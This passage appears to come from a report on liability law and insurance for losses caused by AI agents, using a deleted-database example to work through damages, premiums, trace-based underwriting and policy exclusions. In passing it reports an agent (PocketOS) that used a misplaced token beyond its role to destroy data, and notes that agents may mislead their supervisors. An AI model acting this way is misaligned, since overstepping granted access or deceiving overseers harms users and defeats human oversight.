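
Some US courts avoid this result in medical cases by awarding damages for the lost chance of recovery. The same approach would give the database's owner 42.7% of $300,000, or $128,100. The deployer's expected damages would then match the loss the reviews could have prevented.

The main objection to making deployers pay more is that it could discourage valuable uses of agents. Herbosch himself identifies benefits to outsiders as one of AI's distinct problems for liability law. Suppose a database task is worth $2.20 to the deployer and another 50 cents to its customers. With a review, the task's total cost to all parties is $2.35, so it's worth doing for its combined value of $2.70. The deployer would go ahead under negligence, which leaves it paying $2.05, but would refuse under strict liability because the full $2.35 is more than the task is worth to it.

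Negligence therefore works like a subsidy of 30 cents, and a subsidy is sometimes desirable. But this one equals the harm that remains after the review, regardless of how much the task benefits outsiders, so a riskier task with no outside benefits gets a larger subsidy than a safe task that helps many people. Policymakers who want to reward those benefits would distort decisions less by paying for them directly.

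#### Gabison and Xian: treat the deployer like an employer

Gabison and Xian start from the relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring if it chose an unsuitable worker without proper checks, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the worker. It can also be vicariously liable, which means it pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them well.

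Vicarious liability for agents would make deployers responsible for some of the remaining $0.30 in the database example. A court could ask whether a human employee who took the same action would have been careless. Deleting a live database on a guess would probably count as careless, however thorough the deployer's reviews were. The deployer would then have a reason to consider how many risky tasks it delegates, as well as how carefully it checks them.

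Comparing an AI agent to a human employee has limits. An employee agrees to the job and may fear losing it, but Gabison and Xian point out that an agent can't give real consent, may not respond to human-style incentives, and may mislead the person supervising it. The deployer's choice of agent and permissions therefore matters more, since the deployer can't rely on the threat of dismissal to influence the agent.

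Causation is harder to sort out when several companies contribute to a loss. The PocketOS case, for example, involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's coding agent, Railway's hosting and PocketOS's own misplaced token. Drexel University's Anat Lior told Axios that frontier AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies hosting or deploying a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

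Splitting the loss can weaken each party's reason to prevent it. If strict liability divided the database loss equally among a model provider, a hosting company and a deployer, the review would save the deployer only 90 cents in expected damages, less than half its cost. A negligence rule can avoid this problem by making the deployer pay for the whole loss if it was the only party that failed to take reasonable care. But courts have to be able to tell who was careless, which may require logs from all the companies involved.

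Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users should divide the risk by contract once lawmakers and courts have clarified the default rules. This could put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. But the law still has to protect people who aren't party to the contract, such as the wholesaler in the database example.

#### Weil: charge for catastrophes before they happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil focuses mainly on losses too large for any company to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that developers of advanced AI systems face strict liability and punitive damages. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, normally only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a smaller accident reveals a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe.

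Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but a developer worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. If the same fault also causes ten small accidents a year, punitive damages of $9.5 million in each would make up the missing $95 million. The developer would then have a reason to fix the fault while it was still solvent.

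This approach deals with the judgment-proof problem more directly than raising damages after a catastrophe would. It does little about a small deployer with $150,000 in assets, which can't pay even ordinary damages for one lost database. It also depends on earlier accidents that resemble the catastrophe closely enough for a court to connect the two, and some catastrophes might come without such a warning.

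Setting the amounts is even harder. Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If it were 1 in 100 a year instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages in each small accident would rise from $9.5 million to $950 million, which would bankrupt many companies. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a $300,000 loss, even $9.5 million would be about 32 times the compensation. Legislators might be able to let courts award more, but they would still have to decide whose estimate of the probability to use.

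## How an insurer could price an agent's actions

Liability law makes a deployer pay only after something goes wrong, and only up to what the deployer has. An insurer collects premiums in advance. It loses money if it charges too little for a risk and loses customers if it charges too much, so it has reason to estimate the harm before it happens. If the premium also falls when the deployer takes more care, the expected loss becomes a regular expense that the deployer can reduce.

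### The parts of a premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a charge for tail loss, meaning rare, very large losses. If the database agent takes 1,000 actions a month and its deployer owes the full $300,000 whenever it destroys a database, the expected loss is $3,000 a month without reviews. The $2 reviews catch 90% of harmful actions, so they lower the expected loss to $300 a month.

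Suppose the expenses are $200 a month. The tail charge pays investors a return on the extra money the insurer needs in case of a bad year. An insurer with 1,000 such customers, none of whom reviews, expects 120 losses a year. To pay every claim in all but the worst year in 200, it needs enough money for about 149 losses, which is $8.7 million more than it expects to pay out. If investors want a return of 10% a year for risking that $8.7 million, the charge is $870 a year per customer, or about $73 a month. If all the customers review, the insurer expects 12 losses and needs money for 22, and the charge falls to $25 a month.

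| Per month | Without reviews | With reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3,000 | $300 |
| Expenses | $200 | $200 |
| Charge for tail loss | $73 | $25 |
| Premium | $3,273 | $525 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $2,000 |
| Deployer's total | $3,273 | $2,525 |

The deployer saves $748 a month by reviewing, and can see this without having to suffer a loss first.

Trout and colleagues propose a similar formula. They multiply the severity of a loss by its probability and by the customer's exposure, which here gives $300,000 × 1/100,000 × 1,000 = $3,000. They then adjust for the system's design, the sector and the risk of shared failures, and add a profit margin. Insurers typically measure exposure by revenue or headcount, but Trout and colleagues would ideally measure it by how much the customer uses AI. The choice affects the activity level, because a premium tied to headcount doesn't rise when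 the agent takes another thousand actions, so the deployer has no reason to drop tasks that aren't worth their risk.

Insurance could also help firms that avoid agents because they fear a ruinous loss. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei et al., 2026) simulated 300 firms whose decisions came from a small language model. Over 300 simulated days, 84% of firms ended up using AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they couldn't. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it. But the simulation held constant how careful the firms were and which firms sought cover, the two things most likely to go wrong in a real market.

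### When the insurer can't see the reviews

A deployer who has paid the $525 premium can stop reviewing and save $2,000 a month. The insurer's expected claims then rise tenfold, to $3,000. This weakening of caution is moral hazard, which also came up with cloud refunds. If the insurer expects it, the premium will be $3,273 for everyone, and nobody will have a reason to review.

Asking customers about their reviews may not be enough. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance used to say they had multi-factor login, but "half the time they didn't have it deployed properly". Customers also resist sharing internal data that an insurer could later use to dispute a claim. Some insurers prefer not to check, because they may face a claim themselves if they find a weakness and do nothing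 about it.

Agents' logs can record who approved each action, but Li warns in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the audit trail is often thin. Even a complete log shows only that someone clicked "approve". To test reviewers, an insurer could borrow the method of Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment and add harmless decoys, made to look harmful, to the review queue. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions should reject about 18 of 20 decoys, while one who performs like the experiment's testers would reject about three.

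Some companies want to combine insurance with direct control over agents. The startup Harbor plans to monitor a customer's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). The broker Lockton warns that pricing may have to change as human safeguards become less effective, according to Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (2026).

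Even when an insurer can verify the reviews, the discount has to be large enough to cover their cost. In the example, the insurer would have to take at least 61% off the $3,273 premium to cover $2,000 of reviews. Trout and colleagues cite smaller premium differences elsewhere, of up to about 40% for nuclear plants, depending on their engineering reports, and up to 25% for firms with excellent cyber security. A 40% discount here would be worth $1,309, which would easily cover the two AI reviews from the earlier example, at $200 a month, but not a human reviewer.

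Some evidence suggests that insured firms don't become careless. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, so the survey doesn't show that insurers made anyone more careful.

#### Deductibles and limits

A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. It gives the customer a reason to be careful even if the insurer can't observe the care. But to make the $2,000 of reviews worthwhile, the deductible would have to be more than about $222,000, the same amount an uninsured firm needs to have at stake. The insurance would then pay at most $78,000 of a $300,000 loss, and few firms would want such a policy.

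Deductibles work better for cheap precautions. The AI reviews catch 56.7% of harmful actions, so a deductible of about $35,000 would be enough to make them worthwhile for the deployer. With a $2,000 deductible, running the reviews would reduce the deployer's expected deductible payments by only $11 a month.

A limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the agent could cause a $3 million loss with the same probability, full cover would cost the insurer an expected $30,000 a month. A $300,000 limit makes the policy affordable by bringing that back to $3,000, but the deployer bears the other $2.7 million of the loss or, if it can't pay, the victims do.

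#### Who buys the policy

Customers may also differ in ways the insurer can't see. Suppose half of them have agents that cause a loss once in 100,000 actions, and the other half have agents that do so once in a million. The average expected loss is $1,650 a month. If the insurer charges everyone that much plus expenses, customers with the safer agents pay more than $1,800 for cover against an expected loss of $300. Many of them will go without. The remaining pool is riskier, so the insurer has to raise its price, which drives away more of the safer customers. Economists call this adverse selection. It differs from moral hazard because customers change only whether they buy cover, not how carefully they act.

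Better information helps with both problems. Deductibles can help too, because a firm that knows its agent is safe will more readily accept a high deductible in exchange for a lower premium than a firm with a dangerous agent will.

### Making cover compulsory

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure. The firm with $150,000 in assets expects to lose at most $1,500 a month if it skips reviews. Full insurance would cost it $2,525 with reviews, and much of the benefit would go to the people it might harm.

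Suppose the law requires $300,000 of cover before the firm may let an agent change other people's data. The firm's cheapest lawful choice is to review the agent's actions and pay the $525 premium. Each action then costs about $2.58, including computing, so the firm turns down tasks worth less than that. Without insurance, it would have accepted any task worth more than $1.55. Compulsory cover can therefore correct both how much care the firm takes and how many tasks it gives the agent, and the victims get paid.

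The required cover has to be high enough that the insurer's payment and the firm's own assets together account for at least $222,000 of a loss, the amount needed to make reviews worthwhile. Cover of $50,000 would bring the total to only $200,000, while $100,000 would bring it to $250,000.

The premium also has to depend on the firm's care, or the requirement could backfire. An uninsured firm with $250,000 in assets has enough at stake to review. If the law makes it buy full cover at a price that is the same whether or not it reviews, it no longer has a reason to do so.

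The closest precedent in Trout and colleagues' report is American workers' compensation insurance, which became mandatory in the early 1900s. Workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and Trout and colleagues attribute part of that drop to insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. Machinery and working practices also improved over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the mandate caused.

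### Pricing the record of an agent's actions

The database example assumes that the insurer knows the chance of a loss. Xu and colleagues propose a way to estimate it, which they call trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls and messages. They price each episode, which consists of one customer, one task and one trace. They argue that an insurer can't set the price from the model alone, because the same action could be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial company's live system.

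#### Scoring and pricing one episode

The method first gives each action a risk score:

*risk* = *I* × (*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*U* + *w*₃*T* + *w*₄*A*)

*I* is irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. *B* is the blast radius, *U* the uncertainty about the action, *T* its timing within the task, and *A* how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights depend on the type of work. Since irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that can't change anything scores zero.

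In the paper's main example, a coding agent repairs date-handling code and then converts a live database without a trial run. The conversion has an irreversibility of 0.90 and scores 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90), or about 0.62. Of the other nine actions, only an edit to the code scores above zero, at 0.08.

The method combines these scores, giving 60% of the weight to the average action and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth. It then converts the result to a probability of loss, which comes to 22.1% for this episode. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is

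*P* = (1 + *θ*) × *expected loss* + *λ* × *tail loss*

where the tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, here about $18,327. With *θ* at 0.05, *λ* at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is $12,324. Nobody would pay that to fix some dates. But it would tell the deployer to check the conversion first, since the researchers put an engineer's review at $80.

An insurer can't base a premium on the trace of a task that hasn't started. *Cheap to Run, Costly When Wrong* therefore proposes using completed traces to set prices and the trace in progress to decide whether to pause the agent. A contract could also let the premium rise or fall during a task by a formula agreed in advance.

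The method averages the scores of the riskiest fifth of actions, which can understate the danger of a single action. In the worked example, that fifth is two of ten actions, with an average score of 0.35, but the example uses the riskiest action's score of 0.62 instead. Following the stated rule would lower the probability from 22% to 13%, below the 15% threshold for stopping the conversion. Low-risk actions also lower the average, so if the agent had read 90 more files, the rule would put the probability at about 5%, although the conversion would be just as dangerous. An insurer would do better to price the riskiest actions separately.

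#### What the tests found

Xu and colleagues first tested pricing on five sets of 5,000 invented episodes. A single price for every customer missed an episode's expected loss by $17,700 on average. Pricing from the trace, customer and task cut the average error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. When they simulated customers' choices, the low-risk customers left and the price rose, a pattern known as adverse selection.

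Part of this improvement comes from how the data were made. The researchers drew a true failure rate for each invented episode and then generated the trace from that rate with some noise, so the trace was bound to be informative. The dollar figures also depend on harsh assumptions. Financial tasks fail 15% of the time and cost about $501,000 per failure. No sensible firm would use an agent with the resulting expected loss of about $75,000 per task.

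On real traces, the score is much less informative. Xu and colleagues used it to predict which of 5,000 coding tasks had failed. Given one failed and one successful task, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Task failure is also only a rough substitute for a loss someone could claim.

The second main test used 1,000 real coding traces to compare ways of deciding when to intervene before an action takes effect. The trace rule is to intervene when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the cost of intervening, the same criterion that justified the $2 review.

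| Rule | Share of episodes with an intervention | Tail loss per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | None | About $11,000 |
| Stop every deletion, database or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Follow the trace rule | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The trace rule cut tail loss by 72% with the fewest interventions. More accurate prices alone left tail loss unchanged, because in this test a premium only moved the loss from the customer to the insurer. In a real market, a high premium might also lead a deployer to add reviews or drop the task. The researchers calculated the 72% by assuming how much loss each intervention would prevent, and didn't have anyone intervene in a running task.

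Controls also affect whether insurance is worth buying. With a heavy tail charge (*λ* = 1), 51.5% of the invented episodes were worth insuring without controls, compared with 67.5% with the best control for each. Lowering the charge makes policies more attractive but leaves the insurer less safe. At *λ* = 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated periods, compared with 79.8% at *λ* = 1. These figures exclude any capital or reinsurance the insurer might have.

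#### Assumed losses and narrow roles

The severities come from scenarios that the researchers checked against public incidents, not from insurance claims. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the labelling rules but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say that their results can help compare policies but shouldn't be used as final insurance rates.

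The method also needs an agent with a narrowly defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. The researchers show mathematically that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features it prices, and an agent that may do anything has no natural limit on those features. The database agent would qualify if its password only let it update records. PocketOS's coding agent would have seemed narrow from its job description until it found the misplaced token, so the insurer also has to check an agent's actual permissions.

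### When every customer uses the same model

Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, because the average claim per customer then becomes more predictable as they add customers. A database customer who reviews the agent's actions has expected claims of $3,600 a year. The average across 100 such customers typically differs from that by about $3,300, while the average across 100,000 typically differs by only about $100.

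Suppose instead that all the customers use the same model. Each year there is a 1% chance that its provider releases a faulty version, which destroys a $300,000 database at one customer in three. The average claim in such a year is about $100,000. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²

where *q* is now the chance of the shared failure, *μ*₁ the average claim when it happens and *μ*₀ the average claim otherwise. The number of customers doesn't appear in the formula, so past a certain point adding more of them achieves nothing. The square root of the variance gives the typical deviation.

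| Customers | Typical deviation if losses are independent | Typical deviation with the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $3,286 | $10,231 |
| 1,000 | $1,039 | $9,658 |
| 100,000 | $104 | $9,592 |

With 1,000 customers at $525 a month, the insurer collects $6.3 million a year, but the faulty version would cost it $100 million. With 100,000 customers, both figures are a hundred times larger, so the insurer would still go bankrupt. To survive, it would need about $95,000 of capital per customer. At a 10% return, that capital alone would cost $795 a month per customer, and the premium would rise from $525 to about $1,375.

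A simulation in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows the same effect. In the paper's units of harm, the expected loss per agent was 0.18, but the average in the worst 5% of cases levelled off at about 0.75 as the number of agents grew to 2,048.

Nobody knows the real probability of such a failure. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of business use of these models, so a single fault could reach thousands of policyholders. They also note that each provider runs several model families and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but it helps less if the model keeps running and makes bad decisions. An outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price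 what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). The outage shows how far a shared failure can spread, but insurers can't use it to estimate how often agents will make the same mistake at once.

#### Limits, reinsurance and a state backstop

A limit of $100,000 per customer would cut the insurer's cost in the faulty year from $100 million to about $33 million. The customers and the people they had harmed would bear the other $67 million. Insurers can also exclude failures of the underlying model, though they need good logs to tell those failures from a customer's own mistakes.

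Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. The insurer might keep the first $20 million of claims and pay a reinsurer to take the next $80 million. The reinsurer's expected cost is $800,000 a year, or $67 a month for each customer. The reinsurer also has to charge for capital, but it can use much of the same capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as a model failure. This advantage shrinks if the reinsurer covers many AI insurers whose customers all use the same model.

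For the largest losses, the government may be the only party able to pay. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. In one of Xu and colleagues' scenarios, a shared failure costs a million customers $50,000 each, a total of $50 billion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the terrorism insurance market collapsed, which halted major construction projects until the US government intervened. A government backstop agreed in advance could prevent a similar collapse after an AI catastrophe.

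But a free backstop would bring back the original problem, because taxpayers would bear losses that deployers and model providers had helped cause. If the $50 billion failure had a 1% chance of happening each year, a fair charge would be $500 million a year, or $500 per customer. Charging more for models whose providers release updates to everyone at once would also give customers a reason to prefer providers that release them in stages.

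### Pricing from claims or from tests

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, which reflect what happened on real systems with real users and show what the losses cost. But claims accumulate slowly. If the model changes every three months, 1,000 database customers who don't review would produce about 30 losses per version, enough to estimate the rate to within about 36%. If they all review, there would be only about three losses, and the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times as high. Lawsuits can take years to settle, so a version may no longer be in use by the time the insurer knows what it cost.

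Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on tests of each customer's agent. Ordinary tests estimate how often it fails, and deliberate attempts to break it show how bad a failure could be. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI systems and would benefit if insurers adopted this approach. The argument is still reasonable, because testers can examine the version the customer uses now. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers priced accident risk accurately in the 1970s with very little claims data, which they attribute partly to on-site inspections. The comparison is imperfect, because an agent's design can change every few months, much more often than a reactor's.

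The main drawback is that test conditions differ from real work. Rosanes reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, argues that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how it fails, how often, and whether many customers' agents would fail together. Developers can also tune models to do well on published tests. If a provider keeps outsiders from testing its most capable model, insurers may charge extra for their uncertainty, so customers could pay more even if the model is safe.

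Proeve adds that an error rate can change with the set of questions, the evaluator and the business using the model. He has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often losses occur and how much they cost. An insurer that runs its own tests also isn't an independent judge of those tests.

Insurers could combine claims with test results. Suppose the old version of the database agent caused 30 losses in 3 million live actions, and the new version makes one harmful error in 300,000 test actions. The expected loss for each customer is $3,000 a month based on claims alone and $1,000 based on tests alone. If the insurer counts each old action as a tenth of a test action, it has four losses in 600,000 actions, or one in 150,000, and the expected loss is $2,000 a month. The choice of a tenth is a judgment about how much the new version resembles the old one, and it can determine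 whether human reviews are worth buying. The $2,000 of reviews prevents 90% of the expected loss, which is $2,700 under the claims-only estimate but $1,800 under the combined one, so the reviews are worth buying only under the first.

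## What insurers cover and exclude today

Few insurers price agents this way yet. When an agent causes a loss, the deployer usually has to claim on policies it bought for other reasons, and most of the wording in those policies predates agents.

### One deletion and three policies

When the software company's agent deleted a wholesaler's order records, the wholesaler lost $300,000. Suppose the company also spent $40,000 trying to recover the records and lost $20,000 of its own business. The company has three kinds of insurance.

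Cyber insurance covers forensic work, system recovery, lost business, legal claims and similar costs. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber policies are designed around a specific security event, such as unauthorised access or an attack on a server. In the deletion described here, there was no intruder because the agent used a password the company had given it. The insurer could therefore accept the company's whole account and still refuse to pay.

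Some cyber policies also cover system failures that involve no attacker. The CrowdStrike outage was one such failure, and United says seven of its eight insurers accepted its claim. The software company would have a harder case, because its database worked properly and executed the agent's command.

Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers valid client claims over mistakes in the company's services. It fits the wholesaler's claim best, but it generally doesn't cover the company's own $60,000 loss. The insurer pays only what the company legally owes, so if the contract caps the company's liability at $20,000, the insurer pays no more than that and the wholesaler bears the other $280,000.

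General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The standard US policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so it probably wouldn't pay for the deleted records even if a person had deleted them.

| Loss | Cyber | Professional liability | General liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own costs, $60,000 | Only if the deletion counts as a security event or system failure | Generally no | No |
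| The wholesaler's claim, $300,000 | Possibly, with the same condition | Yes, up to what the company owes, unless the policy excludes AI | Probably not |
| An injury, if the agent had also disabled a warehouse alarm | Generally no | Often no | Yes, unless the policy excludes AI |

Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses PocketOS as its example of a loss with valid credentials and no attacker. That case is less clear-cut than the wholesaler's because Crane had created the token to manage web domains. PocketOS could argue that nobody had authorised the agent to use it, while an insurer could reply that the token gave full authority over the account. The answer may depend on whether "unauthorised" refers to the software's permissions or the owner's intentions. A deployer who deliberately gives an agent broad access can't make PocketOS's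 argument.

### Silent cover

Even if the company's professional policy doesn't mention AI, its general terms may cover the wholesaler's claim. This is called silent cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary property and casualty policies covered hacking losses they had never priced.

Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. The figure is hard to check because insurers that don't ask about agents have no record of their exposure. Without that record, they also have difficulty learning from claims, which are spread across several types of policy.

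Silent cover also weakens the deployer's reason to check its agent. Suppose the company owes the wholesaler the full $300,000, its policy has a $10,000 deductible, and its premium depends only on revenue. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the company's expected loss is 10 cents per action, and the $2 review would reduce that loss by 9 cents.

Doubt about whether the insurer will pay restores only part of the company's incentive to review. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the insurer will refuse, its expected loss rises to $1.55 per action. Review would then save it about $1.40 per action, which is still not enough to justify the review financially.

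### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many US insurers use. In July 2025 it published a set of forms that let insurers exclude generative AI, for use from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of the three general liability forms:

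- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products and completed work

All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. The CG 40 48 form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". This definition includes the language model inside an agent, so an insurer could apply the exclusion even when the harm comes from the agent's actions rather than its text.

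These forms have attracted the most attention, but they would change little for the wholesaler because general liability policies rarely cover lost data anyway. They matter more to a firm whose agent controls machinery or publishes text.

For data losses, exclusions in professional liability policies matter more. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reports that major insurers filed for approval of "absolute" exclusions, which bar any claim that results from any use of AI. Such an exclusion would remove the software company's best chance of cover for the wholesaler's $300,000 loss.

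Some insurers still cover AI losses but add a sublimit, a lower limit for one type of loss. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a firm has $5 million of cyber cover, but only $500,000 of that applies to AI claims. That would be enough for the wholesaler's loss, but if the agent caused a $3 million loss, the firm would have to pay the other $2.5 million itself.

#### How many policies exclude AI?

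Nobody has published a count of policies with generative AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions in regulatory filings by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A record is in force when an insurer may use the form in that state. An insurer that files one form in 49 states could create 49 records, so about 50 nationwide filings could account for all 2,369. Each filing could apply to thousands of policies or to none.

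Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites the same records, but they don't establish that thousands of policies carry the exclusion. Rosanes also reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. The filings are good evidence that large insurers want the option to exclude AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), thinks the extent to which insurers use that option may be unclear at least until customers start to renew their policies.

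#### What an exclusion does to the deployer's incentives

An exclusion can make a deployer more careful. Without insurance, the software company would pay the whole $300,000 itself, so the $2 review would save it $2.70 per action instead of 9 cents and would be worth doing.

This works only if the company knows about the exclusion. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally's claim that most companies have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She doesn't give data for "most", and she has a commercial interest in the problem because her firm, DLTASKOP, aims to help underwriters price AI risk. But a company that missed the change would skip reviews as if it were insured and then have to pay for the loss itself.

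The company must also be able to pay. With $150,000 in assets, it would save only $1.35 per action by reviewing, so it would skip the review even if it knew about the exclusion. For such a firm, an exclusion mostly moves the loss from the insurer to the victim. The wholesaler would recover at most $150,000, whereas silent cover might have paid almost the full loss.

#### Disputes over "arising out of"

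Lyons expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. US courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly, so that a modest causal connection is enough. But they also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly and to resolve ambiguous wording against the insurer, so neither side can be sure of winning.

Matt Levin of Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* also warns that even incidental use may trigger the exclusion.

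Agents make the question harder because people and software often contribute to the same mistake. In the Amazon retail incident involving an outdated wiki, a lawyer could plausibly blame the AI tool, the engineer who followed its advice, or the wiki.

If a policy excludes losses caused by AI, the insurer would want to show that an agent deleted the television season, and the production company would want to show that a person did. If the policy covers only AI failures, each would want to show the opposite. A firm with both policies could end up making both arguments, or recovering nothing because each insurer blamed the cause it didn't cover.

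*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is a development of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle" from the causes of a loss. Marsh earns money from selling insurance and so has an interest in broad cover, but the Amazon example supports Studer's point.

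### How cyber insurers are changing their wording

Cyber insurers have mostly confirmed that they cover AI-related security failures rather than excluding them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now add clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Claims Journal reported in August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing or adapting their policies for autonomous systems.

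QBE's Serene Davis called AI a "risk amplifier" and said that when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the policy still covers the resulting losses. This would help a firm whose agent let a hacker into its network, but it doesn't settle the wholesaler's case, in which no conventional incident followed. Beazley said that companies want broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new cover. MSIG's Ryan Kratz said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

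Some insurers are also discussing narrower exclusions. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Claims Journal that one would exclude losses that a single AI model causes at many organisations at once. Infosecurity Magazine quotes an Aon executive as saying the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one provider's error.

If an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, some insurers may decide that this isn't a cyber event. If that view spreads, cyber policies will explicitly cover AI-assisted attacks but exclude many of the losses that agents cause by mistake.

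### Policies written for AI

Affirmative cover names AI losses in the policy. Trout and colleagues describe two main forms: an AI clause added to an existing policy, often with a sublimit, and a separate policy for problems such as false outputs, leaked data, copyright infringement and damage to a firm's reputation. Limits on the separate policies go up to $50 million.

Claims Journal names Armilla, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as providers of AI cover, and lists model underperformance among the risks they insure. Cover for underperformance may not pay for a rare disaster. Suppose a policy pays if an agent gets more than 1 in 1,000 database updates wrong. If the agent gets 1 in 2,000 wrong, the policy doesn't pay, even if one of those errors destroyed the database. Such a policy would suit a business that loses a little from each mistake, but the wholesaler's supplier needs one that pays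 for the damage from a single action.

Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Claims Journal that cyber policies will "absolutely" cover some agent losses. He thinks the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. This describes the gap fairly, though his company sells cover meant to fill such gaps.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with its own certification standard, AIUC-1. To be certified, an agent must reach set scores in performance tests. Testers repeat these tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard just as often. The standard also requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against their sources and citations that users can see, to guard against false statements. This process comes much closer to testing the agent a customer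 uses now than an annual questionnaire would, but a good average score still doesn't show how the agent would behave with an administrator's password.

Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive, narrow and in short supply, but don't quote a premium. US regulation makes prices hard to find. Insurers generally have to file their rates for "admitted" products with state regulators, but specialist insurers outside that system usually don't, so they can sell AI cover without publishing a price. Rosanes reports that small businesses had no admitted product to replace the cover that exclusions remove.

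Demand is also uncertain. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The database cover in the earlier example costs $525 a month with reviews, or $6,300 a year. A 10% increase in premiums would pay for it only if the firm already spent at least $63,000 a year on insurance.

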